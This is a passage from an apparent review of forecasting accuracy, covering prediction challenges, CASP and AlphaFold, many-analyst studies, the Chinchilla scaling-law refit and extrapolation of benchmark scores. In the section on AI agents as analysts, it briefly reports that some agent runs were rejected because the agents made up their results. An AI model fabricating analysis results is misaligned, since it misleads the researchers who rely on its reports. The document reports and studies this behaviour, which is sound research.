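The two columns are not strictly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample (22% against 15%) and that raises F1. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model from each column on the same people, the survey model had the lower squared error, 0.09 against 0.12. Its advantage came largely from the questions about intentions. Only 38% of the survey models beat a model that used only those questions, and the winner's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the researchers retrained it without them.

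The results showed all the usual signs of a ceiling. Gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method that adds up many small trees, won both parts of the contest. Two newer methods used on the register data, a transformer trained on sequences of life events and a language model fine-tuned on life histories written as text, both scored 0.57. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues tried three ways of combining the top models, and none helped. Training on more people would probably not have helped much either, since the best register model gained little beyond about 100,000.

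Yet the simulated limit is well above the scores the teams converged on. Some of the gap is probably irreducible too, since the simulation assumes that people's intentions never change and that couples who want a child keep trying throughout the three years. The limit is especially generous for the registers, since the simulated forecaster knows everyone's intentions, which the registers don't record. For the survey, the gap may also be smaller than it looks. There were only 395 hidden cases, so the 95% interval for the best score runs from 0.68 to 0.83, while the interval for the lower of the two simulated limits runs from 0.81 to 0.92.

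Sivak and Stulp suggest that the modest accuracy may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes. They may be partly right, but a further test suggests that missing information also matters. Sivak and colleagues gave the best survey model the best register model's predicted probabilities as an extra variable, and the score rose from 0.63 to 0.68. (It started below 0.76 because they had to retrain the survey model on the cases with register predictions.) They attribute the gain to both the additional variables and the larger sample used to train the register model. With so few hidden cases, some of the gain could be luck. Still, combining two sources of data seemed to help, while combining models built on the same data had not.

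### Forecasts of the real future

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked teams to forecast outcomes that had not happened yet, so none were available for training. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of data on 12 American trends, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. They forecast each trend for the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast the next six months.

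The main measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average error by the average error from assuming, in the historical data, that each month would repeat the one before. A MASE of 1 means the two errors are equal, and higher is worse. In the first tournament, the teams' average MASE ranged from about 1 for the easiest trend to almost 6 for the hardest. This comparison is harsh because the historical months came before the pandemic and the forecast months were in the middle of it.

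Comparisons with simple forecasts of the same months are fairer. The organisers used three: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random steps like those in the past), and a straight line through past data. The teams did significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 trends in the first tournament, and on five in the second. A sample of 802 members of the public took part in the first tournament only. The teams did no better than this sample on eight of the 12 trends.

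These results are averages over teams, so they reflect the accuracy of typical social scientists more than the best accuracy achievable. Some of the error was clearly avoidable. About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition instead of a statistical model, and they were less accurate than the teams that modelled the data. Simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. But a straight line still had lower error about half the time when compared with only the five most accurate forecasts for each trend.

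Both tournaments covered November 2020 to April 2021, so comparing them gives an unusually direct measure of the value of extra information. Among teams that entered both, the average MASE for those six months was 2.54 when they forecast in May and 1.99 when they forecast in November with the extra data, a fall of 22%. Practice does not seem to explain the improvement, because newly recruited teams did as well in November as teams updating an earlier forecast.

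The number of forecasts also overstates the amount of evidence. The first tournament produced 359 forecasts, but they all concerned one country in one pandemic. Many teams based their forecasts on the last few months of data, just before several trends left their usual range, so they were wrong together. A contest on AI benchmarks in early 2024 could have produced similar shared errors, with most teams extending existing trends shortly before the first reasoning models appeared.

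### A plateau that ended: protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well researchers can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Every two years, the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, because laboratories either have only just worked them out or will do so soon. Teams typically have three weeks to submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results.

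The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that is in the right place. According to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, a random model scores 20 to 30. A score above 50 usually means the overall shape is right, and a score above about 75 usually means many atomic details are right too. A model that scores about 90 is comparable in accuracy to a structure determined by experiment.

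For a long time the hardest proteins, those without a known relative to copy from, showed little progress. AlQuraishi, who took part in the 2018 round, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) of a ten-year period of "almost absolute stagnation". A related task, predicting which parts of the chain touch each other, was stuck as well. For years only about 20% of the predicted contacts were correct. An early figure for each measure comes from *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions*, a later paper on laboratory methods. The scores in this table do not all cover the same mix of proteins, so only the large differences mean much:

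| Round | Best structure predictions (GDT_TS) | Correct share of predicted contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 35 | – |
| 2012 | – | 21% |
| 2016 | about 40 on the hardest proteins | 47% |
| 2018 | just over 60 on the hardest proteins | 70% |
| 2020 | 87 on the hardest proteins, 92 on all | – |

The first advance corrected a mistake common to many contact predictors. When two positions in a protein touch, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other, so researchers can look for contacts by comparing related proteins and finding positions that change together. But if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. Older methods analyzed each pair separately and falsely reported a contact between A and C. Methods that analyzed all pairs at once could separate direct from indirect links, and in 2016 they almost doubled precision in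 a single round. In 2018, several groups raised precision again with deep neural networks that treated the table of possible contacts as an image.

The AI company DeepMind had the most accurate results that year with its first AlphaFold system, which predicted distances as well as contacts. For the 2020 round it built AlphaFold 2, a new network that took the related sequences as input, rather than summary statistics computed from them, and produced the structure directly. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports that the new system's median scores were 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest proteins. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report that other groups did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 targets.

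Agreement among teams would have been a misleading guide to the limit in 2012. An observer could easily have used it to put the ceiling for the hardest proteins at around 40, which was more than 40 points too low. Many experienced teams had worked on the problem for years, and in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) AlQuraishi recalled that the top groups had often been nearly tied. The teams used different methods, but they shared assumptions. AlQuraishi thinks the standard approach, predicting contacts and then feeding them into a complicated folding program, was so entrenched that most researchers, including DeepMind's at first, found it hard to see that the second step was unnecessary.

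Better information explains some of the improvement since 2006, because the databases of known sequences and structures grew, but it can't explain much of AlphaFold 2's lead in 2020. All the teams had the same sequences to work on, and DeepMind trained its system on public data. Its median score on the hardest proteins was still about 25 points above the next best team's. Since the teams had nearly the same information available, almost all of that gap must have been the other teams' learning error.

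AlphaFold 2 was another gain in AI capability that a well-informed forecaster failed to predict. In December 2018, AlQuraishi extended the recent trend to project an average score of about 85 in four years, but warned that there was no real reason to believe the trend would continue. Scores above 90 on most proteins seemed about ten years away but arrived in two. It is hard to judge from one forecast whether anyone could have done better with what outsiders knew in 2018.

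### Telling a plateau of methods from a limit of the problem

Scores may stop rising because the teams share a learning error, in which case a new method can raise them, or because the remaining error is irreducible with the information available to the teams. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence other than the scores.

For proteins there was such evidence long before 2020. In a Nobel lecture in 1972, Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors of the 2020 round, treat this as established in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). If it is right, a forecaster who knows the sequence faces hardly any irreducible error beyond the errors in the experiments, and most of the shortfall at a score of 40 must be learning error. This was a good reason not to take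 the plateau in scores as the limit of what could be predicted, though it did not guarantee that anyone would find a better method in a reasonable time. AlQuraishi says that before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew whether a solution was possible. There is no similar theory that a child's survey answers at age 9 determine their grades at 15.

Scores for single proteins have since levelled off again. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in between. They conclude that for most proteins, predictions already agree with experiments as closely as experimental error allows.

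This claim is much more convincing than it would have been in 2012, because it does not depend only on the scores. In the 2020 round, predictions matched experimental structures less well when the experimental data had lower resolution. An assessor also looked at 105 amino acids, in seven proteins, where good predictions and experiments disagreed. Of these, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably changed the protein's local shape. For another protein, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's measurements better than the laboratory's own structure did.

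Even so, an earlier estimate of the limit was too low. Before 2020, the best scores on the easiest proteins had levelled off at about 90, and the organisers took that as roughly the highest score to expect. In 2020, the best scores on about two-thirds of the targets were higher than that.

The 2024 round had a second plateau, in RNA, a different kind of molecule. Almost all the RNA predictions were poor when there was no similar known structure to copy. They were no better than in 2022, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer known RNA structures are available for training. If so, much of the error is learning error, which more training data should reduce, even though the scores alone look like another ceiling.

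The Fragile Families results are harder to classify. Models published six years after the winners' results did no better on the same outcomes, which is some evidence of a limit, but protein predictions also plateaued for about ten years before improving again. An estimate of the error in the measured outcomes would help, as it did for proteins. For example, the teenagers reported their own grades, so researchers could ask some of them the same question twice. Random differences between the two answers would be error that no forecast from the earlier data could remove.

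## Many analysts, one dataset

Many-analyst studies usually have no hidden outcome to score the teams against, so they can't estimate a predictability ceiling or even put a lower bound on it. They are still useful to forecasters, because a forecast of AI progress usually starts with someone choosing a benchmark, a set of models and a curve.

### Red cards and immigration

In the best-known study of this kind, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The median estimate was an odds ratio of 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest.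 The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

That range exaggerates the disagreement about the size of the effect. Of the 29 estimates, 22 lay between 1.10 and 1.48, and the largest had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. The teams differed more in how certain they were. One team's estimate of 1.03 was significant because its interval ran only from 1.01 to 1.05, while another team's larger estimate of 1.28 was not significant.

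The teams used 21 different sets of control variables (facts, such as a player's position, that an analysis holds constant). Silberzahn and colleagues could not explain the spread by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or other teams' ratings of their work. A better explanation may be that the question was vague. *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2025) relays the criticism that some teams looked for a simple association between skin tone and red cards, while others tried to isolate racial bias. A team that holds position constant and a team that doesn't can both be right, because they answer different questions.

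The disagreement in a later study was harder to explain. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 models with numerical results. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive, and the rest not clearly different from zero. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and decided in the other 12 that the data could not test it.

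Breznau and colleagues listed 107 decisions and team characteristics that might account for the differences, but together these explained less than 5% of the variance in the estimates. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because they could choose among six outcomes, from pensions to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, not to find the best test. Engzell's objection doesn't explain the 5% figure, because the list of decisions included which outcome each model used. The small sample is a bigger problem. With only 87 team-level cases, the researchers could include only about 18 variables at once in their preferred analysis. Much of the unexplained variance may come from combinations of choices that they could not detect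 with so few teams.

Both studies may have picked questions that were unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) instead took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse each one. In 34% of the reanalyses, the result matched the original to within 0.05 standard deviations. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original, and 2% found the opposite effect. The reanalyses therefore agreed with the original much more often on the direction of a finding than on its size, which is a problem for forecasters because they usually need the size.

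### AI agents as the analysts

In 2026, several groups repeated this kind of study with AI agents instead of people. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including the red-card data. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, some because the agent had made up its results. The results of the remaining runs still varied widely, sometimes in the direction of an effect.

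The researchers could also change the analysts' attitudes, which is hard to do with people. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents told it was implausible and agents encouraged to search for supporting results. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect of beliefs, with agents that held opposite prior views often reaching opposite conclusions. Studies of people also disagree. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results, but *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* cites a many-analyst study in which researchers' views on immigration tended to match their findings.

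Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for one American stock-market fund and asked them to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed. This cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study they imitated took roughly 27 person-years. The middle half of the agents' estimates of yearly growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. Both answers can be correct, since the dollar value of trades can rise while the number of shares traded falls.

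Agents are not yet a full substitute for human teams. Gao and Xiao's agents used a narrower range of methods than people had on the same hypotheses. A fixed list of choices can also miss important ones. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from agents' analyses were not on their list, and they give an example of one that changed the conclusion.

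### Two fits of the Chinchilla scaling law

AI researchers also disagree about what the same data show. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. One of their three methods was to fit the curve

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training, and L and E are the loss and its floor, as before. The researchers used their results to train a model called Chinchilla.

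They did not publish the data as a table. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a figure. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same equation:

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

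The original fit was wrong because the optimiser, the program that searches for the best-fitting values, stopped too early, as one of the original researchers has confirmed. The same fault made the result look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) again recovered data from the original paper and found an interval more than forty times as wide.

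This was a mistake, not a reasonable difference of opinion, and comparing several analyses helped to expose it. The original paper's other two methods had already pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

How much the disagreement matters depends on what someone wants to forecast. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original equation gives a loss of 1.92 and the refitted one gives 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. The gap grows for much larger models because the two floors are 0.12 apart. The two fits differ much more on how many tokens to use per parameter, by a factor of more than three. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that even the refit was consistent with best ratios anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

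### Changing the fit on purpose

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, looked at how often such choices go unreported. Of the 51 scaling-law papers they surveyed, only 19 came with analysis code, and 23 did not describe the curve-fitting method. They then varied eight choices, using the recovered Chinchilla data, another group's training runs, and their own models of 12 million to one billion parameters. All eight choices had some effect on the fitted law, but some had much larger effects than others.

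Some of the largest differences in results came from decisions about which models to train. Using the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for every model, instead of finding the best rate for each, changed the results dramatically. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters did too. A common shortcut for calculating compute made no visible difference.

Two of the results show how an analyst's expectations can end up in the answer. When Li and colleagues used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated best ratio for large training runs was below 18, and when they used only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. On the recovered Chinchilla data, starting the search from the published values gave almost exactly the published law, even though trying 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A researcher who started only from the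 published values might think they had confirmed the original result.

These experiments show how sensitive the fits are to analysts' choices, but not which choices lead to good forecasts. Li and colleagues mostly compared their fits with earlier published laws, which may be wrong. Researchers can only find out how accurate extrapolations are by comparing them with the results of larger models trained later.

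### Has AI progress sped up?

Epoch AI's test for acceleration helps show which choices change a conclusion about AI progress. It used four measures: the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the WeirdML V2 coding benchmark, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The last of these, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the same logistic formula as the mathematics index, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took different tests can then share a scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap. A single number can't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and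 worse than predicted on one involving images.

These are the main choices in the acceleration test:

| Choice | What Epoch AI tried | Does it change the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Four measures | Yes: three show acceleration, WeirdML V2 does not |
| Which models count as the frontier | Models that set a record on release, the main releases of three companies, and two day-by-day versions of the record | No |
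| One slope or two | Eight curves, including a single line and separate lines for reasoning and other models | Yes: a single line rules out acceleration, but it predicted best only on WeirdML V2 |
| Start date | One for each measure | Unknown |

Testing the curves on later data makes the choice between one slope and two less arbitrary, but it doesn't settle how fast progress will be. On each of the three measures where progress sped up, several other accelerating curves also predicted well.

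Ho and colleagues' published capability scores give a rough idea of how much the start date could matter. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025. Scores rose by about 0.17 a year over the first period and 0.72 a year over the second. An analyst with data from March 2023 would see a clear acceleration, while one with data only from June 2024 might see only fast progress. Three models are far too few to test the effect of the start date properly, but they show why it should be tested.

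The choice of trend line also affects the forecast. A single line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rises by 0.43 a year, which would put the best model's capability score at 3.08 one year after GPT-5. Extending the steeper, recent line would put it at 3.37. Using Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability scores to time horizons, the second forecast implies a horizon nearly three times as long as the first.

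The start date may explain part of the disagreement between measures. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Epoch AI also suggests a different reason, which is that the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If that is right, progress really did speed up on some kinds of work but not on others.

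Agreement among three of the four measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the three are not independent. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, and the mathematics index and the broader one both include FrontierMath results. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

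### What the spread tells a forecaster

When many analysts forecast the same quantity from the same information, the spread of their forecasts estimates the part of their learning error that they do not share. As in a prediction challenge, this part is half the mean squared distance between two forecasts. The spread does not reflect mistakes common to all the analysts.

Suppose ten analysts forecast a benchmark score, and the mean squared distance between two forecasts is 50. The unshared part of their learning error is then 25, or a typical miss of five points. Now suppose all ten overlook the same detectable fault in the earlier scores and so forecast 15 points too high on average. This adds 225 to each analyst's expected squared error but doesn't change the distances between their forecasts.

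The calculation fails if the analysts forecast different things. If half of Gao and Xiao's agents had forecast dollars traded and half shares, their answers would have differed widely even if every forecast was as good as possible. The organiser therefore has to define the outcome precisely before treating the spread as error.

A narrow spread can be misleading too, because analysts may copy each other. After their first analyses, Gao and Xiao's agents received written reviews from other AI agents, and the spread hardly changed. When each agent then saw the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank substantially, mostly because agents imitated those reports. None had received new market data. Human forecasters who all start from the same well-known trend line could agree for much the same reason.

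## Extrapolating from smaller and earlier models

Most numerical forecasts of AI performance extend a curve through the results of existing models. A developer may use the scores of smaller models to predict how a planned model will do, while an outsider may use this year's scores to predict how next year's best model will do. Once the new model has been tested, researchers can measure how far off the forecast was.

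### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method has two steps. The forecaster predicts a model's loss from its training compute, using the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α), and then converts that loss into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, use a curve of this kind. With ordinary loss as the input, it is

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(k(L₀ − L)).

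Here γ is the score a model would get by guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose the loss follows L = 1.8 + 0.6·(C/10²²)^(−0.1), where C is the number of operations used in training, and the test has four options. These are the forecasts from two possible S-curves:

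| Training compute | Loss | Accuracy, curve A (L₀ = 2.20, k = 20) | Accuracy, curve B (L₀ = 2.15, k = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.56 | 25% | 25% |
| 10²² | 2.40 | 26% | 26% |
| 10²³ | 2.28 | 38% | 34% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.18 | 70% | 54% |

The loss falls smoothly, but accuracy hardly changes between the two smallest models and then climbs quickly. A forecaster who had only those two models could not tell which curve was right, and the curves' forecasts for the largest model differ by 16 points. Small errors in the predicted loss also matter on the steep part of the curve. If the largest model's loss were 0.02 higher than predicted, an error of less than 1%, curve A would give an accuracy of 63% instead of 70%.

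Differences in training data are another source of error. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on some benchmarks. Predicting from loss instead of compute doesn't fully solve this problem, because publicly available models with the same average loss also got different scores. Ge and colleagues think this happens because average loss counts every token equally, although some tokens are much more informative than others about a particular skill.

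The forecaster also has to choose which text to measure the loss on. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed clearly better. On another benchmark, switching from C4 to code reversed which group looked better.

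### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

OpenAI gave an early demonstration that forecasts from small models could work. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it extrapolated results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute (described in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). It forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. On that scale, going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so even models that nearly always fail provide useful information. The average followed a smooth curve, although some individual problems did not.

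A year earlier, Jason Wei and colleagues had drawn attention to tasks on which models below a certain size scored near chance, while larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and said they could not be predicted from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 11% and 35%. Scoring only whole answers therefore makes steady progress on individual digits look like a sudden gain.

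This argument explains some jumps but probably not all of them. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some abilities stayed "stubbornly emergent". Krajewski and colleagues cite evidence that some breaks are real and occur when the loss falls below a threshold. Also, a person who needs a correct sum has little use for one with nine correct digits and a wrong one. A smooth metric helps them only if the forecaster can convert it into the chance of a correct answer, which is difficult in real tasks because the errors are not independent.

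Whether a jump was predictable depends partly on whether anyone could have measured the smooth metric beforehand. If forecasters in 2021 could have scored individual digits and extrapolated the result, then a surprise about whole answers was learning error. A metric that someone found only by looking at the large model's results is much weaker evidence about what was predictable.

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues described a further difficulty with forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests. To be marked correct, a model must give the right option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Suppose two models give the right option a probability of 0.4. One gives 0.2 to each of the three wrong options and is marked correct, while the other gives 0.5 to a single wrong option and is marked wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers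 change as models grow, and the average loss gives little information about that.

### Filling gaps and predicting larger models

How accurate a forecasting method looks depends heavily on which results the researchers hide from it. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, using 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The results covered 313 tasks and 51 models from six families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built in much the same way. Each record also gave the number of worked examples in the prompt. Ye and colleagues hid some of the records, trained a small neural network on the rest, and had it predict the hidden scores:

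| Hidden results | R² | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen records | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| All records for randomly chosen pairs of family and task | 0.89 | 7.4 |
| All records for several families on a whole group of tasks | 0.86 | 8.4 |
| All records for the largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13.1 |
| All records for the largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27.1 |

Random records are easy to predict because the network's training data contain similar records. If the hidden record is a model's score with two worked examples in the prompt, the training data may include the same model's scores on the same task with one and three. This resembles the Fragile Families Challenge, in which teams could learn from other children's results in the same year, but it is quite different from predicting the scores of a model that nobody has tested.

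The results for the largest GPT-3 and the largest PaLM probably differ because the PaLM test was the only one of the five that required going well beyond the sizes already seen. When Ye and colleagues hid the largest GPT-3, the network could still learn from bigger models in other families. The largest PaLM had 535 billion parameters, more than any other model in the data, and the next-largest PaLM had about 64 billion. The network's predictions for the largest PaLM were only slightly better than predicting the same average score for every record.

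The easy test, which used random records, also hid differences between methods. The neural network and a method that combines many decision trees both scored 0.95 on it, but on the hidden families and tasks the network scored 0.86 and the tree method only 0.77.

Emergent tasks were almost as predictable as the others when the hidden records were chosen at random, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95. One set of arithmetic tasks known for sudden improvement was among the easiest to predict. Ye and colleagues suggest that this was because the network's training data included the same jump in other models, or with other numbers of worked examples. Such data can't help predict the jump in the first model to make it. The network also sometimes predicted jumps that didn't happen.

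A further experiment shows how easily information about the answer can leak into a backtest. Ye and colleagues used 10% of the largest PaLM model's results only to choose the network's settings and decide when to stop training it. The R² on the remaining 90% rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Researchers who try several forecasting methods on past data and publish the most accurate one may unintentionally get a similar advantage.

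### How many benchmarks follow a curve

Lourie and colleagues reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks to find out how often accuracy follows a simple curve. That study had related accuracy to a measure of loss using a formula with three adjustable constants. They found a close fit for only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

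Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves and did not predict the scores of larger models, so the 39% is not a forecasting success rate. A task's average might be predictable even if its curve is noisy, and a smooth curve might change course later. The figure also depends on how researchers run the tests. On one multiple-choice benchmark, scores rose smoothly in one study but not in another, which used fewer answer options. On a second benchmark, scores appeared to show no trend because the models were too similar in loss.

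Krajewski and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion five months later. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and skipped the loss altogether, predicting accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α.

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. If α were 0.2, ten times the compute would raise Q from 50% to 65%. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on larger runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute.

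The direct formula had an average relative error of 1.96%, compared with 6.35% for the two-step method with an S-shaped curve. In accuracy, the errors were 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points. Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step method does worse because its second step magnifies errors from the first, as in the invented example above. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the direct formula had a higher average error, 4.7%, and the error on one programming benchmark was 13.4%.

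These results don't contradict the 39%, because the conditions were much more favourable. All the models in the main test used the same training recipe, data mixture and number of tokens per parameter. Before fitting, Krajewski and colleagues also dropped every run that scored less than five points above chance. That is reasonable if a developer has already trained models that can do the task a little, but it leaves out the hardest case, in which every existing model still scores at chance. When they trained a second set of models on C4 alone, scores in mathematics and programming stayed at chance, which left no useful data for fitting the formula on those tasks.

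### Forecasting the rest of a training run

A forecaster who can watch a model being trained has more information, and two papers from 2026 use it. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks. Its inputs were the scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probability the model assigned to each token in a sample of text, and it predicted the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the average loss.

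The comparison favoured the S-curves in one respect, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But they gave only the neural network the early scores of the run being forecast. Most of the network's advantage seems to come from this extra information rather than from better use of the same information. Across the ten benchmarks for which the paper lists results, the average error is 3.6 points for the S-curves and 1.8 for the full network. A version of the network given only the early scores, without loss or token probabilities, averages 2.1.

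The network also gave 80% ranges for its forecasts, and the true score fell inside them 77.6% of the time, so they were nearly the right width. The S-curves' errors were about four times as large on models with different architectures, sizes and training data as on new runs of familiar models, which differed only in their random starting points.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to detect progress earlier on tasks that a model can't yet do. They ran expert solutions through the model and recorded how well it predicted each token. A model that can't produce a solution may still get better at predicting the steps of a correct one, so these measures can improve while the benchmark score stays at chance. This is similar to scoring individual digits instead of whole answers.

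They tested the idea on one seven-billion-parameter model, using results from the first 80,000 training steps to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. Forecasts from the new measures had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measures gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, so their lower average error comes mostly from avoiding large misses. On HellaSwag, for example, their error was 0.3 points, compared with more than nine for both alternatives.

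All of the outcomes, only ten in total, came from the same run, so the effective sample size could be quite small. Patel and colleagues didn't test forecasts of accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks, where an early signal would be most valuable. A forecaster outside the company also couldn't use either method on an unreleased model, because both require access to the model during training.

### From one generation of models to the next

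Predicting the performance of models from other developers, or from a later year, means allowing for changes in how people build them. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to versions of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. It predicted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's scores on arithmetic, common sense and translation to within about three points. But its common sense prediction for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from a later family, was 26 points too low. Gemma 2 2B had used less than a third of the compute of the smaller Llama, so extra compute cannot explain why it did so much better than predicted.

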